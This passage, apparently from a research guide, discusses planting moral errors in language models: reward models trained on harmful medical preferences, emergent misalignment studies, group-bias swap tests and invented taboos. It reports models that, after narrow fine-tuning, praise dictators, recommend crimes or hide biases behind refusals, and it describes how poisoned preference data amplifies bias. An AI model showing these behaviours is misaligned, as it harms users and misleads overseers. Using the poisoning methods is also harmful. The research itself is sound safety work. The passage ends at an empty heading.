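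The model's overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about 5 points, so it had not simply become less capable. A control model that learned to prefer polite medical advice over equally sound but less polite advice chose harmful answers in 9.5% of pairs.

Puri and Prakash also measured how strongly the models preferred each answer. The original model scored sound advice about 37 points higher than harmful advice on average. Models trained on harmful preferences scored harmful advice higher, but only by 2.6 to 3.6 points. The politeness control still scored sound advice higher, but only by 3 points. So training on a narrow preference shrank the gap whether or not the preference was harmful, and training on harmful preferences also reversed it. A real reversal can therefore be much weaker than the exact change of sign in the example of the apple and the pod.

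On the safety questions of the standard test, the reward models lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy but did not start to prefer unsafe answers in general. Ordinary language models changed less than reward models when Puri and Prakash trained them on the same pairs, though one language model came to favor harmful answers in 67% to 71% of pairs, up from 25%. A reward model and the language model it trains may therefore respond differently to a planted reversal.

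### When raters reward heroism

People sometimes give feedback that favors worse outcomes without meaning to. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues put a simulated driving agent in 200 situations where a collision was unavoidable. The agent could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right, and the utilitarian answer was whichever action injured the fewest pedestrians. Two college students with no training in ethics compared pairs of the agent's choices and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned from their answers and supplied most of the agent's reward.

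The trained agent gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test situations. In about half, it favored self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, as the raters had. When the researchers removed the human feedback and used only a programmed reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

The raters' feedback probably caused the difference, but the agent may not have learned their values accurately. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 situations, yet the agent trained on human feedback never did it. The paper attributes part of the decline to a reward model that overfitted noise in the raters' preferences. Two raters are also too few to distinguish a shared moral view from personal quirks.

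A model that admires self-sacrifice could give similar answers to one that ranks more suffering as better. If a model prefers outcomes with more casualties, the experimenter needs to test it on cases with no opportunity for heroism to tell which value it has learned.

### Emergent misalignment

No published experiment has tested whether planting reversed welfare judgments changes a model's unrelated behaviour. The closest evidence comes from training on harmful advice, which, like reversed welfare judgments, favours options that leave people worse off. Such training can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on flawed examples in one narrow area behaves badly in many others.

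Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content.

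The headline figure exaggerated how common these answers were. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on the 48 questions it had registered in advance.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the finding to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler features. They compared the features before and after training. The one that controlled misalignment most strongly was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o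 misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data.

According to the researchers, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Some of those characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, along with the rest of their behaviour. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to almost completely remove the broad misalignment of a model trained on insecure code.

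### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers on their test.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found a higher threshold in a similar experiment with GPT-4o. Moral effects were noticeable only when more than 75% of the financial, health or legal data was wrong, and insecure code had no moral effect at any share they tested. However, they contradict these results in their discussion, where they write that dangerous answers rose tenfold with only 10% to 25% bad data, so the paper is weak evidence for any exact threshold.

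An experimenter who reverses 10% of welfare verdicts may therefore see no spillover, while one who reverses all of them may see a lot. Comparing a total reversal with a small amount of group bias would then not show whether a difference in spillover came from the kind of error or the amount.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. Models learned this narrow solution when the researchers penalised them for changing their behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, they learned the general solution of being broadly misaligned, which fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance of the model's internal activity. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. Experts the researchers surveyed beforehand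 failed to predict emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the idea that the general solution uses something already present in the model. In an open 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers found a small set of internal directions common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

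### Which models show it

Emergent misalignment is less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

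By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice, which is closer to a reversed welfare judgment, became misaligned. Stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of what the models had learned. This is partly because Schreiber and Goldstein's test includes questions about harm and human safety, which overlap with reckless medical advice. But 7 of the 12 also became less truthful, which the advice had not directly taught them to be.

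*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that small properties of the training data can change the results. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples mostly because the answers differed in length. Clean and reversed verdicts should therefore be equally long, especially if they include explanations.

### Value learning or a change of character

If a model trained on reversed welfare verdicts is given new cases and condemns giving a painkiller to the patient in more pain, it may have learned a specific value, that more suffering is better. Or it may have taken on a character that gives bad answers in general, in which case its verdict on the painkiller has little to do with how it ranks pain.

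A change in a model's character alone can affect its answers about welfare. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire on moral values. Models that had become misaligned through training on trivia moved towards the opposite of their original values, especially on questions about care and harm.

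But "character" may suggest too uniform a change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between a question's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73. Models simply told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, also cut misalignment by about half on average, with the content unchanged. A reversal might therefore spread from clinics to hospitals and care homes without affecting the model's answers about politics.

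Asking the model about itself won't settle the matter. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some misaligned models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers and still identified as aligned. Training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The experimenter can check for this by asking the model to answer as several very different people and seeing whether the answers still differ.

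A better test is to train another model on wrong trivia answers, with no welfare cases at all. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Reversed verdicts on new welfare cases | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean welfare verdicts | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong trivia answers | 28% | 20% |
| Reversed welfare verdicts | 85% | 20% |

The trivia model learned nothing about welfare from its training data, so the increase in reversed welfare verdicts from 3% to 28% comes from a broad change in behaviour. The welfare model changed by the same amount on unrelated questions but reversed far more welfare verdicts. The broad change can't easily explain the additional 57 percentage points, which suggests that the model learned something specific about welfare. There would be little reason to think this if it had reversed only 30% of the verdicts. The comparison works best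 when both models change by similar amounts on unrelated questions, which may require adjusting how long each one trains.

The way the experimenter presents the reversal may also affect which change occurs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models false versions of 12 recent news events. Some training answers only asserted the false outcome, while others described a coherent world in which it had happened. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained with the first method, those that still represented the true outcome more strongly were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96). If moral verdicts work similarly, a reversal that contradicts what a model has learned about pain is especially likely to cause a broad change when it is asserted without a coherent world around it.

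An experimenter could try to avoid this by describing a society in which favoring the patient in less pain makes sense. The natural explanations are that pain builds character, purifies people or punishes them for past wrongs, and these bring back the exceptions the experimenter had to rule out. Making a reversal easier for a model to accept therefore makes it less certain that the reversal is an error.

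## Bias against a group

In the clinic, an evaluator with a group bias approves of giving the only dose to patient A, who is in more pain, unless A belongs to a particular group. Most people today would readily call this an error, which makes it attractive to plant. But group membership sometimes affects how people should treat someone, and models have already learned a lot about real groups.

### Three forms of the bias

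Suppose the group is an invented people called the Norvians. The evaluator might condemn an act because of who did it. For example, it might approve when other nurses give A the dose but condemn a Norvian nurse for doing the same.

The evaluator might instead count a Norvian patient's pain for less. Suppose it multiplies a Norvian's pain score by a weight w, between 0 and 1, before comparing patients. If w is 0.5, a Norvian with a pain score of 8 counts as a 4. The evaluator still approves of treating them before someone with a score of 3, but not before someone with a 5. If pain scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the Norvian is always the one in more pain, then

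share of verdicts that are wrong = 1 − w

A weight of 0.5 makes half of these verdicts wrong, and a weight of 0.9 only a tenth. When both patients are Norvian, the weight cancels out and the evaluator judges correctly. A model that labels treating either patient as wrong has learned a cruder rule than the evaluator's.

The evaluator might also punish Norvians more harshly. For example, it might call any nurse's theft of a dose wrong, but recommend a week's suspension for most nurses and dismissal for a Norvian. The experimenter can't record this difference with only the labels "acceptable" and "wrong", so they need a scale of penalties. A model may extend one form of the bias to the others, so tests should cover all three forms, whichever one the experimenter plants.

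### The swap test

The usual way to detect group bias is to change only the group named in a case and check whether the verdict changes. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) defines an unbiased model as one that gives identical responses to identical facts, whatever group a person appears to belong to. Names, universities and postcodes can also signal a group, so the experimenter has to change them too or leave them out. The experimenter can then score each pair of cases in the same way as two wordings of one act.

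An answer that changes with a person's race or gender is not always biased. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They judged that the answer should stay the same in 67% of the pairs and change in 15%, and that either was reasonable in the other 18%. They acknowledge that these labels depend on contestable value judgments.

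For some groups, a swap doesn't produce a valid pair. *AmchiBias* (2026), a study of stereotypes in the Indian state of Goa, includes communities defined by occupation. If a sentence about such a community mentions its trade, a model's preference for the original over the swapped version may reflect facts about who does that work rather than prejudice.

A model can also pass the test by ignoring groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a benchmark of cases where group differences matter and cases where they don't. In one legal example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men but not women. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the part of this benchmark about values. Asking a model to decide, before answering, whether the group difference mattered gave the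 best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler.

Some of the benchmark's answers are disputed, such as its answer that there should be efforts to increase the share of college teachers who are Black. A clearer test for the clinic would use a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. A model that gives the same verdict whether or not the patient is pregnant is not using the relevant facts.

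### Why membership alone is irrelevant

Suppose A's pain, needs and past conduct are the same whether or not A is Norvian. Then the only difference is group membership, which has no weight in any of the main moral theories. A utilitarian counts equal pain equally, and a Kantian owes every person the same respect. A contractualist would say Norvians could reasonably reject a principle that leaves them in severe pain to spare someone else a mild ache. A virtue ethicist would call the evaluator unjust.

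Consistency alone does not show that the verdict is an error. Hare's principle of universalizability rules out favoring particular individuals, but being Norvian is a general feature that many people could have. An evaluator who sincerely accepted going without the dose if they turned out to be Norvian would satisfy the principle. Hare called such people fanatics. Calling the verdict an error therefore relies on the moral assumption that pain matters equally whoever feels it. Whole societies have rejected that assumption, but few people would now defend doing so.

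### Partiality and useful information

Most people think parents may save their own child before a stranger's, and many think governments should put their own citizens first. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first has to work out whether morality permits him to choose his wife, Williams argued, he has had "one thought too many". An evaluator who accepts a nurse favoring her own son has therefore not clearly made a mistake, although many people would say that a nurse's job requires impartiality.

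Partiality depends on who is acting, since each parent has a reason to favor their own child, whereas the biased evaluator counts Norvians for less whoever the nurse is. This difference doesn't reliably separate acceptable partiality from bias, because favoring one's own race also depends on who is acting, and few people would defend that. The safest approach is to specify that the nurse has no connection to either patient and that the clinic requires equal treatment.

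Group terms can also carry information about risk or need. A different answer was required or reasonable for 23% of the 1,144 pairs that Demir and colleagues made from a collection of health questions. Wang and colleagues give the example that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one. The experimenter can deal with this by stating the individual facts. If the case specifies how much pain each patient is in and that the drug is equally safe and effective for both, a nurse would not need to know either patient's group.

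### A bias against criminals

Some groups are defined by what their members do, which makes it harder to say whether a judgment about those groups is biased. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a very small model on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. The model predicted these choices with 77% accuracy. They then estimated how much each type of character changed the probability that the model would favor saving that character's group. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, while a homeless person lowered it by 4 and a criminal by 10.

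They traced the bias against criminals mainly to one attention head, a component that controls how much the model draws on each part of its input. They scored each head by multiplying the variation in its attention by the strength of that attention's correlation with the bias. They did not switch this head off to see whether the bias disappeared, so the evidence is only correlational.

Even if the head does cause the preference, that wouldn't make the preference a mistake. A retributivist might say that criminals have a weaker claim to be saved, and a utilitarian might expect them to do more harm in future. Others would reply that a past crime has no bearing on whom a car should hit, especially when nobody knows what the crime was. Neither defence applies to the homeless person. Yet both results are just negative numbers, and the one for criminals, which is easier to defend, is larger in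 magnitude. For a planted error, the experimenter should choose a group that people are born into or assigned to at random, so that nobody can defend the bias by pointing to what the group's members have done.

### Real and invented groups

If the planted bias is against a real group, the model's earlier training has already exposed it to both prejudice against that group and condemnation of that prejudice. The prejudice may make the planted verdicts easier to learn, but the condemnation may make the model resist them.

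Safety training adds another complication, because when a model refuses to answer, its bias can seem to have been corrected. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models on questions about groups defined by features such as caste, race and religion. When asked to choose between people from two groups for a role or resource, the models refused 16.1% of the time on average. When they did answer, they made the stereotypical choice 98% of the time. They also refused more often to link a group with a bad trait than with a good one (13.6% versus 3.4% for race).

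Invented groups avoid this history, and the experimenter can easily check that neither name gives an advantage. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) assigned models to a "Group Blue" or "Group Green" with no explanation, and swapping the colors changed the results by less than 1%.

However, inventing the groups does not prevent refusals. In psychology's minimal-group task, participants divide resources between members of groups that have no real significance. People often favor their own group anyway, as *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) explains. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave such tasks to gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. Some groups were based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and others had nonsense names and were assigned by coin flip.

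| Groups | Refusals when the prompt did not name the study | Refusals when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Nonsense names | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Bose suggests that naming the study made it clear that the task with nonsense names was a harmless exercise. The results come from one model, with 160 trials for each figure. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software did not recognize their curly apostrophes and counted the refusals as unreadable answers.

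A model may also treat an invented group as part of a story, or assume that the clinic has an unstated rule about Norvians. It could then condemn the nurse without concluding that Norvians matter less. The case should therefore say that Norvians are simply people born in the north of the town and that no special rule applies to them.

Since each kind of group has different weaknesses, an experimenter can run one arm with a real group and one with an invented group, using otherwise identical cases. In the invented arm, a second model should learn a bias against the other group, to rule out an effect of the name. The results might look like this:

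| Training | Planted verdict | Clean verdict | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group, control | 4% | 84% | 12% |
| Real group, planted error | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Invented group, control | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Invented group, planted error | 80% | 17% | 3% |

Counting refusals as corrections would give a correction rate of 65% for the real group and 20% for the invented one, but the true rates are 25% and 17%. Most of the apparent difference comes from refusals. The model still shows somewhat less bias against the real group, because it gives the planted verdict in 58% of the cases it answers, compared with 82% for the invented group.

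### Bias that nobody planted

Training can bias a model against a group even when every example is acceptable. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on about 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about gender equality among people. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and scores of 70 or more counted as failures.

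| Model | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% |

Unlike emergent misalignment, the change was mostly confined to questions that resembled the training data. Bakman and colleagues had written the test questions to resemble that data, but failures remained well above their original level when the questions were reworded. Adding general safety data did not solve the problem, but adding as few as 25 good answers about gender equality did.

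Some of the failures may not be prejudice. One question was how a mentorship coordinator could avoid discrimination. The trained model's answer was that sex should affect eligibility only when it matters for things such as "reproductive status" or "safe pairing". That reads like breeding advice misapplied to mentorship, and it doesn't favor either men or women. A swap test would help distinguish this confusion from a bias against one sex.

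A moral training set could have a similar effect. Sound verdicts about pregnancy or age might teach a model to sort patients into groups where it shouldn't. Suppose a model judges it wrong to treat Norvians in 2% of cases before training and 50% after training with planted errors. If a control model trained only on sound verdicts reaches 30%, the planted errors explain only 20 of the 48 points. Without the control, researchers would attribute the whole increase to the planted errors.

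Reward models can introduce group bias too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers that different groups of Americans gave in opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups by closeness of match was fairly consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Several models also rewarded stereotypes, and describing the intended group in the prompt barely helped. Most of these data are from 2024.

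Demir and colleagues gave a newer reward model identical answers to prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. It scored the answer higher for the white person in 69.0% of comparisons and for the man in 73.8%. A constant advantage like this has no effect when training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers that a model had written for the group named in the prompt, which rewards the model for treating groups differently. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that image reward models ranked pictures of white people higher even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". An experimenter who uses a reward model should therefore test it by swapping the race or gender in the prompt before planting any errors.

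Preference training can also exaggerate a bias. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) planted one by ending answers with names that suggested a gender and a race. Simulated annotators, most of whom favored certain names, then voted on pairs of answers. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name associated with Black people won about 67% of the time. A small model trained on the votes went from using such names about half the time to 99% of the time.

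The reason is that the training method multiplies the odds of a favored answer by

e^(c/β)

where c is the size of the bias in the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If c is 0.7 and β is 0.2, the odds rise about 33-fold, which turns an even split into 97%. A planted bias may therefore look much stronger after preference training than after training on labelled verdicts, so comparisons between kinds of error should use the same method.

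Ferrara and colleagues also proved that one can't tell from the votes whether all the annotators share a bias or the answers really differ in quality. Adding a constant c to the quality of every answer with a favored name, and subtracting c from every annotator's bias, leaves the probability of each vote unchanged. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, one can still infer from the votes how their biases differ, so a model could learn which annotators are prejudiced if only some are.

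### What the model has learned

A model that condemns treating Norvians may have learned at least three things: to value Norvians less, to value outsiders less, or to predict an evaluator who is prejudiced against Norvians. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to leave some combinations out of the training data and test the model on them afterwards.

Suppose every nurse in the training set works in a town where Norvians are a minority, and no other minority appears. Each case names its evaluator, but not the evaluator's opinion. Evaluator 1 judges all the cases about Norvians and makes the planted errors. Evaluator 2 judges only cases without Norvians, and judges them correctly. The model is then trained on both evaluators' judgments, but none of them show how Evaluator 2 would judge a Norvian's case.

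In each new case below, A is in more pain and the nurse gives A the dose. The table shows the verdict each lesson predicts.

| New case | "Norvians count for less" | "Outsiders count for less" | "Evaluator 1 is prejudiced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is Norvian, Evaluator 1 | Condemn | Condemn | Condemn |
| A belongs to another minority, Evaluator 1 | Approve | Condemn | Either |
| A is Norvian in a Norvian town, B is not Norvian, Evaluator 1 | Condemn | Approve | Condemn |
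| A is Norvian, Evaluator 2 | Condemn | Condemn | Approve |

The first case can't distinguish between the three lessons, although it is the obvious one to test. The second is ambiguous because people who are prejudiced against one group are often prejudiced against others, and a model that predicts evaluators may have learned this from human writing. The case set in the Norvian town distinguishes a bias against Norvians from a bias against outsiders, because A is a local there and B is the outsider.

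Switching to Evaluator 2 is the best test of whether the model has tied the bias to one evaluator. If the model condemns under Evaluator 1 but approves under Evaluator 2, it has learned whose verdicts are biased and can still give the unbiased one. If it condemns under both, it may have adopted the bias, or may expect every evaluator in the experiment to share it. The experimenter can then ask the model for a verdict in its own words, without naming any evaluator, and check whether it still condemns.

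## Taboos on harmless acts

An evaluator with a taboo condemns acts that harm no one, break no promise and violate no right, such as a nurse using the left hand. This differs from a group bias, which makes an evaluator count some people's suffering for less.

An experimenter can plant a taboo that people really hold, such as one on eating pets, or make one up. Defenders of a real taboo would deny that it is a moral error. An invented taboo avoids this dispute, but a model may learn it as a rule of etiquette rather than a moral rule.

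### Harmless offences in three cities

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Half came from richer backgrounds and half from poorer ones. They heard stories the researchers had written to offend without describing any harm. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it.

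After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The interviewer also described one country where people often did the same thing and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were fine or one was bad. The table shows adults' answers about the dog, with 30 people in each group. The richer adults were all university students.

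| Group | Stop or punish the family | One country's custom is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 57% | 60% |
| Recife, students | 40% | 13% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 50% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 33% | 17% |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 80% | 57% |
| Philadelphia, students | 10% | 7% |

Almost all students on a Philadelphia panel would reject a taboo on eating dogs, while most of the poorer adults in the same city would accept it. Across all the stories, the adults' judgments differed more by social class than by country, as Haidt has since emphasised.

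Differences in perceived harm don't seem to explain why some groups condemned these acts more than others. Adults in the different groups mentioned harm about equally often. They named a possible victim in 38% of cases, usually the person who did the act. Haidt and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only cases where the participant said that nobody was hurt but that seeing the act would bother them. The poorer adults still judged 60% to 79% of these acts universally wrong, compared with 10% to 33% for the students.

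Some of the stories would not make good planted taboos. In one, a son breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave. In another, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a majority of adults thought this could harm someone. The stories about the flag and the dog fit the definition better.

### Moral dumbfounding

In later interviews, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues challenged people to defend such verdicts. The best-known story is about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Participants often objected that a child might have birth defects or that the siblings might suffer emotionally. The interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both harms. Many then admitted that they couldn't explain why the act was wrong, but still insisted that it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it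 as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, with reasons added afterwards.

Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that most participants didn't believe the story. These participants doubted that siblings could do this without harming themselves or their family, so they did have a reason to condemn it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later found that people who cite harm in these interviews often fail to apply the same principle to other acts, so at least some of the reasons may be rationalisations.

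This dispute means that experimenters can't assume readers will believe a case that says nobody was harmed. They should ask both the panel members and the untrained model who, if anyone, the act might hurt, as Haidt and colleagues asked their participants. If the model predicts that the family will catch a disease from eating the dog, its condemnation may come from a factual mistake about food safety.

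### Moral and conventional rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguishes moral rules from conventional ones. Children typically say that hitting someone is wrong in every country, even where adults allow it, but that coming to school without a uniform is wrong only if the school requires one. Turiel thinks children learn the difference by seeing that hitting hurts people. He also thinks that all cultures base morality on harm, rights and justice.

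The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this with interviews in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where people treated many rules about food and clothing as universal moral obligations. One rule was that widows must not eat fish. Turiel and colleagues answered that people in Bhubaneswar did see harm in a widow eating fish, because they believed it would arouse her sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. On this account, they disagreed with Americans about the facts.

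Haidt and colleagues asked about harm to address this objection. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered by an act matched judging it universally wrong in 70% of cases, while seeing a victim matched in only 56%. In the permissive groups, seeing a victim was the better predictor. People in some places also distinguished much less between morality and convention. For example, 87% of poorer children in Recife said that breaking a school's uniform rule was universally wrong, compared with 3% of richer children in Philadelphia.

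Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, instead counts a norm as moral if it rests on moral emotions such as disapproval. A taboo on eating dogs would then be a moral norm for anyone who feels such disapproval at the practice, even if they see no harm in it. Turiel's test is easier to use on a language model, because it requires only answers to questions.

### When a taboo is a real disagreement

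Shweder describes three ways of thinking about morality. The ethics of autonomy is about harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community is about duty, respect and a person's role in a group. The ethics of divinity treats people as spiritual beings who should avoid pollution and seek purity, so an act can degrade the person who does it even if nobody suffers.

Many religious rules about food and sex make sense within an ethics of divinity. A believer may also say that a forbidden act does violate a right, because it wrongs God or breaks a covenant. An experimenter who calls such a rule an error assumes that only harm, promises and human rights matter. If a model learns the rule, it may have moved towards a view that millions of thoughtful people hold.

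An evaluator who condemns everyone who breaks a religious rule may misrepresent the religion. Jewish dietary law, for example, binds only Jews, so an observant Jew need not think it wrong for non-Jews to eat pork.

People also defend taboos on grounds other than purity. Haidt and colleagues sorted the reasons adults gave for their judgments. Only 12% mentioned disgust, sin, human dignity or similar ideas, while 24% appealed to ideas such as duty or respect. Another 11% just restated the rule, such as by saying it's wrong to eat your dog.

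Real taboos will therefore often fail the screening procedure, because most members of one culture may accept them. An experimenter can still use a real taboo to study which moral standards a model adopts, but should not report the clean verdict as correcting a known mistake.

### Inventing a taboo

The left-hand rule resembles a real custom in parts of South Asia, the Middle East and Africa, where many people consider it rude to hand something over with the left hand. This custom probably appears in a model's training data, so the model could reasonably infer that a left-handed nurse insulted the patient.

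A stranger rule avoids this problem. Suppose the evaluator condemns any nurse who gives a dose while carrying an even number of coins. The patient cannot see the coins, so they can't be a sign of disrespect. Nobody defends this rule, and it is hard to think of a moral theory that would support it.

However, the verdict is clearly an error only if "wrong" means morally wrong. If the clinic had banned even numbers of coins, a nurse who had agreed to follow its rules would break a promise by ignoring the ban. Specifying that the clinic has no rule about coins would exclude this possibility.

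The text a model first learned from contains a great deal about pain and prejudice, but almost certainly nothing about the ethics of carrying an even number of coins. Before the experiment's training, the model will probably approve of the nurse because nothing in the case counts against the act, but it has no earlier verdict on the rule itself. If it condemns the nurse after that training, it has learned to treat a harmless act as wrong because an evaluator did, so reproduction measures how readily the model moralises on an evaluator's word.

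Correction is also informative, provided the model has learned to recognise the cue. The model cannot be repeating what people have written about this rule, but it may be repeating a common general view that an act which affects nobody else is nobody else's business.

### A moral belief or a house rule

A model that condemns the nurse may have learned that carrying an even number of coins is morally wrong, that this clinic forbids it, or that this evaluator dislikes it. Suppose all the training cases take place in one clinic. Evaluator 1 judges every case that mentions coins, and Evaluator 2 judges only other cases. The experimenter can then ask about new situations:

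| New case | "It is morally wrong" | "This clinic forbids it" | "Evaluator 1 dislikes it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waiter with an even number of coins serves a customer, Evaluator 1 | Condemn | Approve | Condemn |
| A nurse in the same clinic, Evaluator 2 | Condemn | Condemn | Approve |
| A nurse in the same clinic, no evaluator named, and no rule forbids the coins | Condemn | Approve | Approve |

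The last case is a version of Turiel's test. It is most useful if the training cases don't mention whether the clinic has a rule, but then the planted verdict is less certain to be an error. The experimenter can train two copies of the model, one on cases that say the clinic has no rule and one on cases that don't mention rules.

The same test should include a clearly moral act, such as pushing a child off a swing, and a clearly conventional one, such as coming to school without a uniform. Suppose the model condemns the nurse in 90% of ordinary cases but in only 35% when no rule forbids the coins. If it condemns the push 98% of the time and the missing uniform only 30% of the time when no rule forbids them, it is treating the coins much like the uniform. If it also stopped condemning the push, it would probably be taking the question to be about rules, and the test would show little. People's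 answers can be hard to interpret too. Only half of the students in Recife told Haidt and colleagues that pushing a child off a swing was universally wrong.

A model might also have learned only to associate the words "even number" with condemnation. To check, the experimenter can describe a nurse who carries no coins but treats an even number of patients.

### Training on unpopular tastes and toilet humour

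Spillover is worth testing for even when the planted error is a taboo, which contains nothing harmful. Two experiments from August 2025 found emergent misalignment in models trained on answers that were odd or offensive but harmless, though neither experiment planted a taboo.

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to give unpopular answers to questions about taste in art, music and similar subjects, such as naming out-of-tune recorder solos as a favourite kind of music. The trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. Training on popular preferences, expressed just as forcefully, had a much smaller effect. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the answers were mild and came with long explanations. The main result also held for Qwen2.5-32B, an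 open model.

Woodruff chose some of these unpopular tastes after noticing that models already misaligned by other training tended to express them, then asked a Claude model for more. The results show that some harmless preferences can cause misalignment, but a random set of odd preferences might cause less of it.

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained GPT-4.1-nano on 200 questions paired with correct answers about excrement. One answer suggested that a farmer spread manure to improve crop yields. Another AI model checked the answers and found nothing harmful. Bostock then asked the trained model the original study's eight main questions 200 times each. It rarely gave harmful answers, but did so much more often than before training. One harmful answer encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which can produce toxic gas. A control model trained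 on ordinary answers to the same 200 questions gave fewer harmful answers.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on scatological answers. These rates depended heavily on how they graded the answers. With one scoring method, changing the AI grader from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate for unpopular tastes from 3.72% to 8.02% for the same answers. Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, had commented on Bostock's post that training on harmless data can by itself produce rates of 1% to 2%. The effect therefore seems real but small in this model, and only matched controls can show how much of it comes from the offensive content.

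### Why harmless data might misalign a model

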